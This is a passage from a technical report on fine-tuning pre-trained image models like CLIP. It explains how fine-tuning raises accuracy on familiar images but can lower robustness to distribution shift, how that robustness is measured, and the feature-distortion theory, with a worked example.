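# Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Vision Models: Accuracy Versus Robustness to Distribution Shift, and Counterfactual Images as a Remedy

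## What is fine-tuning, and what does it do to accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. It is a common way to build an image classifier because few groups can afford to train a large image model from scratch, but many can download one and adapt it to their own photographs of wildlife or road signs. Fine-tuning normally makes the model much more accurate on photographs that resemble the fine-tuning data, but often makes it less accurate on images that differ from that data, such as sketches or pictures of objects in unusual surroundings.

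### Pre-training and the image encoder

The first, general round of training is called pre-training. For years the standard dataset for it was ImageNet, about 1.3 million training photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced hand-made labels with the text that accompanied images online. They collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained two networks together on them. The resulting model, CLIP, is the starting point for much of the later research on fine-tuning and robustness.

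CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. An image's vector is called its features. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version), so CLIP can compare an image directly with a sentence. It does this using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

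Pre-training uses batches of image-text pairs and doesn't require a fixed list of classes. In a batch of N pairs, there are N × N ways to match an image with a text, of which only N are real pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to increase the similarity of the N real pairs and decrease the similarity of the other N² − N. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's own text from 32,768 candidates.

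The image encoder in ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a design from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Transformers were originally a tool for text and expect a sequence of items as input, which an image is not. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore cut the image into equal squares, or patches, and feed the patches in as if they were words. An image of H by W pixels and patches of P by P pixels give N = HW/P² patches. For ViT-B/32 the image measures 224 pixels on each side and the patch 32, which makes a grid of 7 by 7, or 49 patches. (The "B" stands for the "base" size of the network and the "32" for the patch. ViT-B/16, with patches half as wide, has 196 of them.)

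Each 32-by-32-pixel patch holds 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The model then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Each of the model's 12 layers updates every vector with information from all the others. By the end, the class token contains information from the whole picture, and CLIP maps its final state to the 512 features.

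### Classification without task training

CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to sort. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a lemon." The text encoder turns every sentence into a vector, and the user scales each vector to length one and stacks them as the rows of a matrix W, one row per class. For a new image x with features f(x), the class scores are

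scores(x) = W f(x) / ‖f(x)‖,

which is simply the cosine similarity between the picture and each class name. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A model that classifies in this way, with no labelled images from the target dataset, is a zero-shot model.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by putting "A photo of a" before the class name, and another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 sentence templates. With these refinements, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, an older standard network trained on all of ImageNet's labelled training images.

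The zero-shot model is much weaker on more specialised tasks. Radford and colleagues report poor results on tasks such as classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and recognising German traffic signs. On most datasets, the model scored 10 to 25 points below a simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the same image features. This gap is a strong reason to use labelled examples when they are available.

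### Vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing

To use labels, one adds a classification head to the encoder, a single linear layer that turns the features into one score per class. The matrix W of class-name vectors, built from text, is already such a head, and CLIP users often start from it. The alternative is a new head with random or zero weights.

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how wrong the model is during training. To compute it, the scores are converted to probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of labelled images.

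Vanilla fine-tuning applies these steps to every weight in the model, encoder and head alike. In the notation of Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + λR(θ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on image xᵢ with label yᵢ, and R is a generic penalty such as weight decay, which discourages large weights. The penalty does not refer to the pre-trained model. Apart from the starting point, nothing in the formula holds the encoder near what it learned in pre-training.

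Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the head. A "base"-size encoder has roughly 86 million weights, while a head that maps 512 features to 1,000 classes has 512,000. Linear probing can change how the model combines its pre-trained features, but it can't change the features themselves.

### Two accuracies that move apart

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images for which its top prediction is correct, and it depends on where those images come from. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) distinguish in-distribution (ID) performance, measured on new samples from the training distribution, from out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, measured on samples from a different distribution. In the experiments discussed here, the classes stay the same but the source, style or setting of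 the images changes. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy can be wide even for easy classes. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 that gets 98% on new CIFAR-10 images and 82% on STL, another collection of everyday objects.

The zero-shot model has not been trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not strictly "in-distribution" (ID) for it, and Wortsman and colleagues avoid the term for that reason. This report follows the usual practice of calling ImageNet accuracy "ID accuracy" whenever ImageNet is the fine-tuning dataset, both before and after fine-tuning.

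In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), Xiao, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for 10 passes through the data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.4% to 75.9%. Average accuracy fell from 48.7% to 44.2% on five other sets of images with ImageNet classes, which included sketches, artworks and objects on unusual backgrounds.

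Of the five test sets in the average, accuracy rose only on ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected using ImageNet's own procedure, where it went from 55.9% to 64.7%. It fell on the other four, with the largest drop, 12.3 points, on artworks and other renditions. Fine-tuning helped on images that closely resemble ImageNet's, whether or not they came from the original collection.

Larger CLIP models show the same pattern.

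| CLIP model | Training on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy (ID) | Average of five shifted sets (OOD) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | None (zero-shot) | 63.4% | 48.7% | Xiao and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | Vanilla fine-tuning | 75.9% | 44.2% | Xiao and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | Vanilla fine-tuning | 80.7% | 52.8% | Xiao and colleagues |
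| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | None (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% | Wortsman and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | Linear probing | 85.2% | 72.6% | Wortsman and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | Vanilla fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | Wortsman and colleagues |

The largest model starts from a much higher accuracy on the shifted sets, but vanilla fine-tuning lowers it by 4.8 points, about as much as for the smallest model. Linear probing, which trains only the head, achieves 8.6 of the 9.6 points that vanilla fine-tuning gains on ImageNet and loses only 0.8 points on the shifted sets. For this model, most of the loss on the shifted sets therefore comes with the changes to the encoder. Kumar and colleagues found a similar difference across ten distribution shifts and more than one kind of pre-trained model. Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning raised average ID accuracy from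 83% to 85% and lowered average OOD accuracy from 66% to 59%.

The size of the loss depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Xiao and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵. Wortsman and colleagues compared that rate with one ten times smaller on ViT-B/16 and found that ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, while accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. With the smaller rate, Xiao and colleagues' baseline might well have lost less than 4.5 points. Choosing settings by ID accuracy alone is also risky, because models with similar ID accuracy can differ widely under distribution shift.

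Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) still note, in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, that fine-tuning CLIP often lowers accuracy under distribution shift. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points but lowered its accuracy on artworks and other renditions from 77.6% to 65.6%.

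### A case from wildlife monitoring

Ecologists need software to identify the animals photographed by camera traps, which are automatic cameras left in the field. General-purpose models often give labels that are too coarse. DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife, labels both red and grey squirrels "squirrel", although British law protects the red and treats the grey as an invasive species. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, fine-tuned DeepFaune on 28 UK classes and reached 88.8% accuracy at this finer level, compared with 56.5% and 59.0% for two general models. Much of this gain comes from having the right labels. At DeepFaune's own coarser level, its latest release scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor and gave similar accuracy on outside images.

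A fine-tuned model may be less accurate on images from places or seasons that its training images did not cover. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a classifier can learn the background along with the animal. Fergus cites an earlier classifier for Parks Canada, also fine-tuned from pre-trained networks, whose accuracy was 95.6% at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones. A team that tested it only at existing cameras would have greatly underestimated its error rate at new locations.

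The Canadian figures show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar places, but we can't tell from them whether the network would have done better without fine-tuning. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) made that comparison at 20 cameras, using BioCLIP 2, a model that can recognise species zero-shot. They divided each camera's pictures into successive periods, typically of 30 days, fine-tuned the model on everything up to a given period, and tested it on the next one. Average accuracy was 75.8% for the zero-shot model and 53.2% after plain fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras.

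Changing seasons and backgrounds explain only part of the shortfall. The two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures at a typical camera in the wider study, so the model trains on very few examples of the rest. Even when Jeon and colleagues trained on pictures from all periods together, which largely removes the shift over time, plain fine-tuning still fell short of the zero-shot model at 214 of 546 cameras. But combining a loss that corrects for rare species with a technique that trains only a small set of added weights raised average accuracy at the 20 cameras to 82.2%, above the zero-shot model.

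For CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, the fine-tuned model scores higher on ImageNet itself, at 75.9%, while the zero-shot model scores higher on the shifted sets, at 48.7%. Xiao and colleagues think a single model can match or beat both scores. If every red admiral butterfly in a dataset sits on a flower, a model can come to treat the flower as evidence for the butterfly. They therefore mask some patches of each training image and refill them from other images, so that object and surroundings no longer go together as they did in the data. They then train the fine-tuned model to represent these edited, or counterfactual, images as the original CLIP does. Because the method combines the editing with this tie to the original model, it is not obvious how much the editing adds.

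## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Most studies of fine-tuned CLIP models measure robustness on the same five test sets. All five show objects from ImageNet's classes, but their images come from different sources than ImageNet's test set or look different from it. CLIP ViT-B/32's unweighted average accuracy across the five sets fell from 48.7% to 44.2% after vanilla fine-tuning.

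Wortsman and colleagues describe all five as natural shifts, meaning nobody altered the images after collecting them. The differences come from lighting, location, artistic style or how people collected the images. Researchers create synthetic shifts by editing existing test images, for example by changing their brightness or contrast. Techniques that protect a model against synthetic shifts usually do little against natural ones.

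### The five ImageNet test sets

The table describes the sets and gives Wortsman and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after vanilla fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | ImageNet classes covered | Zero-shot | Vanilla fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New images, collected by ImageNet's original procedure | 1,000 | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 200 | 77.6% | 65.6% |
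| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| ObjectNet | Objects rotated, seen from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds | 113 | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong | 200 | 49.8% | 36.7% |
| Average | | | 58.1% | 53.8% |

Three of the sets cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For these, Xiao and colleagues use the highest-scoring class among those in the test set as the model's answer. On ImageNet-R, for example, they ignore the other 800 classes. This makes the task easier, since a random guess is right once in 200 tries instead of once in 1,000. CLIP's higher accuracy on ImageNet-R (77.6%) than on ImageNet-Sketch (48.2%) therefore doesn't show that it recognises paintings better than sketches.

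Other details affect the score. ObjectNet has its own class names, and zero-shot CLIP gains 2.3 points on it if the user builds the classifier from those names instead of ImageNet's. ObjectNet's images also have red borders, which testers have to remove before running the model.

The average gives each set equal weight, whatever its size or number of classes. In the table, a gain of 9.0 points on ImageNet-V2 offsets part of the losses on the other four sets, so the average loss is 4.3 points with ImageNet-V2 and 7.6 points without it. Some papers leave out ObjectNet, so a reader has to check which sets an "OOD average" includes before comparing it with one from another paper.

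### Wildlife and satellite images

Researchers often also evaluate on two datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practical use. For these, they fine-tune the model on each dataset's own training images instead of ImageNet.

The first, iWildCam, contains camera-trap photographs. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, count 182 animal species and 129,809 training images. The OOD test images come from different cameras. Because some species are far more common than others, the usual metric is macro F1. For each species, precision is the share of the model's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of that species' pictures that the model identifies. F1 combines them as

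F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A classifier that recognised only the two commonest of 182 species would have a macro F1 of about 1% at most, even if those two species filled most of the pictures. Singh and colleagues themselves report average accuracy per class, so their scores are not directly comparable with macro F1.

The second dataset, FMoW (Functional Map of the World), contains satellite images in 62 categories, such as "hospital". The OOD images differ from the training images in place and time. Papers usually report ordinary accuracy for the ID test and, for the OOD test, accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Other robustness tests similarly report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst.

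Vanilla fine-tuning raises the OOD score on both datasets. Morelli and colleagues list these results for CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Test | Zero-shot | Vanilla fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 8.7 | 47.2 | 38.5 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 11.0 | 35.6 | 24.6 |
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 20.4 | 68.6 | 48.2 |
| FMoW, OOD accuracy in the worst region | 18.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 |

The zero-shot model is poor at both tasks, so it has little accuracy to lose. The concern is that much of the gain from fine-tuning does not carry over to new cameras or regions. By contrast, the average OOD score usually falls on the ImageNet sets.

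Papers can use the same dataset for different tests. Kumar and colleagues also use FMoW, but train on images from North America and test on Africa and Europe. Their OOD accuracy of 32.0% for vanilla fine-tuning is therefore not comparable with the 40.2% in the table.

### Effective robustness

Among models trained on ImageNet alone, those with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy as well. A method that raises both may simply produce a better classifier, without making it any less sensitive to shift. Effective robustness, a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, is an attempt to separate the two effects. Wortsman and colleagues define it for a model f as

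ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

Acc_ref is accuracy on the reference data, here ImageNet, and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted data. The function β gives the expected OOD accuracy of a model trained only on the reference data, given its ID accuracy. A positive ρ means that the model is more accurate on shifted images than expected from its ID accuracy.

To find β, researchers measure the ID and OOD accuracy of a range of standard models. They convert each accuracy x to its logit,

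logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On these scales, the models lie close to a straight line, and linear regression gives its slope w and intercept b. Converting back to ordinary accuracies gives

β(x) = σ(w · logit(x) + b),

where σ is the inverse of the logit.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that w = 1 and b = −1.5. With a slope of 1, the intercept multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁻¹·⁵, or about 0.223. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.223 gives odds of 0.89 to 1, so its expected OOD accuracy is 47.2%. Three imaginary models would then have these scores:

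| Imaginary model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy, β | Effective robustness, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, zero-shot | 70% | 55% | 34.2% | 20.8 points |
| B, fine-tuned version of A | 80% | 52% | 47.2% | 4.8 points |
| C, a weaker model | 60% | 55% | 25.1% | 29.9 points |

Fine-tuning model A to produce model B lowers OOD accuracy by only 3 points but lowers effective robustness by 16. An ordinary model with the same gain in ID accuracy would have gained about 13 points in OOD accuracy.

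A high ρ does not guarantee a better model. Model C has the highest effective robustness of the three, but it is less accurate than model A on ID images and no more accurate on OOD images. Kumar and colleagues warn about this case. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy with a method minus its OOD accuracy without it. They count a method as an improvement only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

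Effective robustness also depends on a clear trend among standard models. Singh and colleagues note that earlier studies found one for ImageNet and iWildCam, but that the evidence is mixed for Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. If standard models don't lie near a line, β is a poor guide to expected accuracy.

Comparing the OOD accuracy of models with nearly equal ID accuracy avoids the need to fit a trend. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 86.2% on ImageNet and averaged 68.6% on the five shifted sets. An EfficientNet-B6, trained independently of CLIP, scored 86.5% and 62.3%. The fine-tuned CLIP model was therefore still more robust than the EfficientNet, although fine-tuning had lowered its OOD accuracy.

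The same comparison works for two ways of fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues picked checkpoints (saved stages of training) at which vanilla fine-tuning and a version that trains the head first both had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On STL, the OOD set, vanilla fine-tuning scored 81.8% and the head-first version scored 90.2%.

### Choosing settings without looking at the test

To choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, researchers usually try several values and keep the model with the best accuracy on ID validation images, which they hold out from training. Xiao and colleagues, for example, set aside 10,240 ImageNet training images for this purpose. They use the shifted sets only for the final test.

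Shifted test sets stand in for conditions the developer has not foreseen. If researchers choose the settings that do best on sketches, accuracy on sketches no longer measures how well the model would handle unforeseen conditions.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters by selecting models on OOD data. Across their ten shifts, average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3% for vanilla fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probing. On FMoW, vanilla fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing, which reached 37.1%.

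Selecting on ID data also has a weakness, because Wortsman and colleagues' comparison of two learning rates showed that settings with almost the same ID accuracy can differ widely under shift. Selecting this way can even favour the less robust setting. In their experiments, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8.

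Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy may not have the best OOD accuracy. They still select checkpoints by ID accuracy because this is common practice and treats all methods alike. But it makes the result for vanilla fine-tuning depend heavily on which settings they happened to try.

Some published figures don't follow the rule. Wortsman and colleagues report results for WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, with an equal mix and with an "optimal" mix. They use the test scores to choose the optimal mix separately for each column of results. For ViT-B/16, this adds 0.5 points to the average over the five shifted sets and 2.4 points on ImageNet-A. The equal-mix results are fairer to compare with other methods.

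### One baseline, four different results

Papers on robust fine-tuning usually compare new methods against a vanilla fine-tuning baseline. Four papers report results for this baseline using CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The averages below cover the four shifted sets that all four papers report, and exclude ObjectNet.

| Result | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
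| Vanilla, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 40.5% | 27.8% | 48.1% |
| Vanilla, Xiao and colleagues | 80.7% | 70.4% | 64.0% | 45.1% | 35.2% | 53.7% |
| Vanilla, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 46.3% | 36.7% | 54.9% |
| Vanilla, reprinted by Morelli and colleagues | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Zero-shot, Morelli and colleagues | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 59.5% |

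Vanilla fine-tuning lowers OOD accuracy by more than 11 points in the first row but by 0.4 points in the fourth. The four versions differ by only 1 point in ImageNet accuracy and 1.3 points in ImageNet-V2 accuracy. They differ almost entirely on the test sets that look least like ImageNet, with a range of 19 points on ImageNet-R and 17 on ImageNet-A.

The training recipes differ. Wortsman and colleagues start from the zero-shot head, built from class names, and use a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 512 images. Xiao and colleagues follow most of that recipe and get a similar result. Kumar and colleagues start from a random head, use batches of 128, and try learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The lowest is more than three times the rate in the other two papers.

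Kumar and colleagues also use stronger augmentation, applying random crops and horizontal flips to the training images. This probably doesn't explain their low baseline, because removing it lowered accuracy on both ID and OOD images. The random head and the high learning rate are more likely causes.

It is hard to separate the effect of training the head first from that of lowering the learning rate. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole model, average accuracy over the four sets rose to 60.5%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 81.7%. But they also tried lower learning rates in the second stage, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, so the comparison changes both factors. They did not find their results very sensitive to the learning rate, although they never tried vanilla fine-tuning at the lower rates that the other papers used.

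The cause of the high baseline in the fourth row is less clear. Morelli and colleagues took that baseline from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues on another method, StarFT. A lower learning rate is one possible explanation, since it could produce a difference of this size given the 8-point effect that Wortsman and colleagues found.

The gain a paper reports depends heavily on its choice of baseline. Xiao and colleagues' masked-image method and SAE-FT, Morelli and colleagues' method of limiting how features change, both average 64.6% on these four OOD sets. The masked-image method's gain is 10.9 points over Xiao and colleagues' own vanilla model, while SAE-FT's is 5.5 points over the baseline in Morelli and colleagues' table. Comparing only the gains would make the masked-image method look about twice as effective. On ImageNet, SAE-FT is slightly ahead, with 82.9% against 82.4%.

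Reprinting results from another paper can cause a similar problem within one table. Morelli and colleagues reprint WiSE-FT's 64.4% from Wortsman and colleagues, whose vanilla model averaged 54.9%. WiSE-FT added 9.5 points to the model it started from, but it seems to add only 5.3 when compared with the table's 59.1% baseline.

Estimating a method's gain fairly requires a vanilla model trained with the same recipe, including a search over low learning rates. Without one, comparing final ID and OOD accuracies is safer than comparing gains. The zero-shot model is also a steadier reference because it involves no fine-tuning. Its average accuracy over the four sets is between 59.4% and 59.6% in the three papers that list it.

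### Limits of the test sets

Images that are out of distribution for ImageNet may resemble CLIP's training data, which consists of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, where sketches, cartoons and paintings are common. Singh and colleagues consider it unclear which datasets are in or out of distribution for such a model, so they exclude CLIP from the standard models used to define β.

Exact copies of test images are one part of this problem. When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they searched for such copies in 35 datasets, found a median overlap of 2.2%, and estimated that it raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Duplicates alone are therefore unlikely to explain CLIP's high zero-shot scores. But a search for duplicates does not address the broader issue that CLIP may have seen many other pictures in the same styles.

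If CLIP saw similar images during pre-training, part of the zero-shot model's apparent robustness is familiarity with their styles, and part of the loss in fine-tuning comes from forgetting those styles. That loss still matters to someone who needs to classify sketches, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of image. Comparing methods that start from the same CLIP weights is safer because they share the same exposure, although a method that stays close to the original model may keep more of this advantage.

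A single average can also hide differences in what each method does well. On ViT-B/32, the masked-image method averages 53.1% over the five test sets, compared with 52.4% for WiSE-FT. It leads by 1.7 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, but trails by 0.5 on ImageNet-R and 0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Xiao and colleagues suggest the two methods improve different aspects of robustness. A benchmark with more artworks and fewer photographs could reverse the ranking.

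The individual test sets also don't isolate the cause of a model's errors. ObjectNet changes viewpoint, rotation and background together, so a low score does not show that a model relies on backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one network misclassified for any reason. Testing for reliance on backgrounds requires images that vary the background separately, as in the bird dataset Waterbirds.

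In many recent comparisons, methods differ by only a few tenths of a point. In Morelli and colleagues' table, SAE-FT averages 64.6%, a simple penalty on changes to the features averages 64.5%, and WiSE-FT and StarFT both average 64.4%. Over three training runs, the standard deviation of SAE-FT's score was 0.1 points for the average and 0.4 for ImageNet-A. On iWildCam, its OOD score was 38.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6, larger than its lead of 1.0 over StarFT.

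The spread in accuracy across repeated training runs also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 images, a model with 53% accuracy has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. Smaller test sets have wider margins. The margin on the difference between two models is usually narrower when they are tested on the same images than on separate samples, because they tend to get the same ones right. Calculating that margin requires comparing the models' results image by image.

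Small differences in evaluation can matter as much. Wortsman and colleagues report an average of 58.1% for the zero-shot ViT-B/16 in one set of results and 58.4% in another. This difference is larger than SAE-FT's lead over WiSE-FT.

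## Why does fine-tuning lower accuracy on shifted data, and when does it not?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes an encoder's features along directions that occur in the training data and leaves other directions unchanged. The classification head adapts to the changed features, so it works less well on images that depend on the unchanged ones. They proved this for a simple linear model, and their experiments with deep networks mostly agree with it. But fine-tuning can raise accuracy on shifted data if the pre-trained features are poor or if the new images closely resemble the training images.

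### A worked example

Suppose that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by a single number v. The prediction is

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

After pre-training, b₁ and b₂ both equal 1/√2, or about 0.707. Multiplying this feature by √2 gives the right answer for every input. The head starts at v = 0. All the training inputs lie on the x₁ axis, so the example needs only one training point, (1, 0), with correct output 1.

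Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and changes v until the prediction for (1, 0) is 1. This happens at v = √2, which makes the trained model x₁ + x₂. This model also predicts the correct value for (0, 1), an input unlike anything in the training data.

Fine-tuning changes the head and the encoder together. The squared error on the training point is (vb₁ − 1)². Since b₂ does not appear in it, b₂ stays at 0.707. With very small steps, the other two numbers change at the rates

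dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v.

So v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, 4(1 − vb₁)vb₁, and their difference, v² − b₁², stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. The only positive values that meet both conditions are v ≈ 0.884 and b₁ ≈ 1.132.

The fine-tuned model is about x₁ + 0.62x₂. It is correct on the whole x₁ axis, but it predicts 0.62 for (0, 1), where the correct answer is 1. The head should have grown to 1.414, but it stopped at 0.884 because b₁ had also grown, making the feature strong enough in the x₁ direction for a smaller head to fit. The feature did not change in the x₂ direction, so a head of 0.884 is too small there.

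Stopping early would not help. The head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884, so the prediction for (0, 1) is never better than 0.62 during training.

### The general theorem

The general model has the same form, f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x has d numbers, the matrix B turns them into k features, and v holds the k weights of the head. Kumar and colleagues assume the training inputs leave many directions uncovered. In their example, the inputs have 10,000 dimensions, the training data span 5,000 of them, and there are 100 features. S is the set of directions the training data span, and S⊥ is the set of directions at right angles to all of them.

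Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, and let Y hold the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

For any direction u in S⊥, Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero. Fine-tuning therefore never changes the features of an input in S⊥, which is why b₂ stayed the same in the worked example.

The head and the encoder also cannot change independently, because the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, just as v² − b₁² did. Predictions in S⊥ rely on the original features, so they are right only if the head reaches its ideal value. But moving the head that far also changes the encoder along S, which makes predictions there wrong. In the example, a head of √2 would force b₁ up to about 1.58, and the prediction for the training point would be 2.24 instead of 1.

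Theorem 3.3 turns this conflict into a lower limit on the OOD error, which holds at every time t during fine-tuning:

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs. The table explains the other quantities and gives their values in the worked example, for OOD inputs that vary equally in both directions.

| Quantity | Meaning | Worked example |
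|---|---|---|
| σ_min(Σ) | How much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Σ is the average of xxᵀ. | 1 |
| cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) | How well inputs from outside the training directions can produce every pre-trained feature. R₀ is the set of input directions to which the pre-trained encoder responds. | 0.71 |
| k | Number of features | 1 |
| w⋆ | The correct linear function, with length ‖w⋆‖ | (1, 1), length 1.41 |
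| φ² | Error of the starting head v₀ compared with the ideal head v⋆: the absolute value of (v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)² | 4 |
| ε | Upper limit on the error of the pre-trained features | 0 |

With these values, the right-hand side is 0.24. The square root of the actual error after fine-tuning is 0.38, which is consistent with this lower bound. The bound's exact value matters less than how it depends on each quantity, because Kumar and colleagues include an unspecified constant when they use it later in their proofs.

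The limit rises with the starting error of the head, φ. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the head starts at zero or at random values, fine-tuning always leaves some OOD error, whereas linear probing leaves none. Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the features are imperfect, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's as the features approach the ideal ones.

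In this model, linear probing has lower OOD error than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning has lower ID error when the pre-trained features are imperfect. For example, if the encoder supplies only the sum of x₁ and x₂, no head can turn it into x₁ + 0.5x₂. Fine-tuning can change the feature itself and fit the training data exactly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers two-layer linear networks trained on squared error with infinitely small steps. A vision transformer is not linear, and it uses the same weights for every image. A training step that changes its features for photographs of dogs will usually change its features for sketches of dogs too, so few images keep exactly the same features. Kumar and colleagues list non-linear networks, different learning rates for different layers, and explicit penalties as open problems.

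Even for linear networks, the proof shows only that fine-tuning makes errors in some directions outside the training data, and the claim that it does so in all of them is a conjecture. The theorem's lower bound on error also contains a −ε term, which makes the bound negative if the pre-trained features are poor enough. In that case, the theorem no longer rules out a perfect fine-tuned model.

The theorem also compares fine-tuning with linear probing, whereas the losses reported for CLIP are usually relative to the zero-shot model. In the theorem, the damage comes from a head that starts far from its ideal value. Wortsman and colleagues started from the class-name vectors instead of a random head, and their ViT-B/16 still lost 4.3 points on average over the five shifted sets. A random head therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some distortion would still be consistent with the theorem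 because the class-name head may not be ideal for ImageNet.

### Ten distribution shifts

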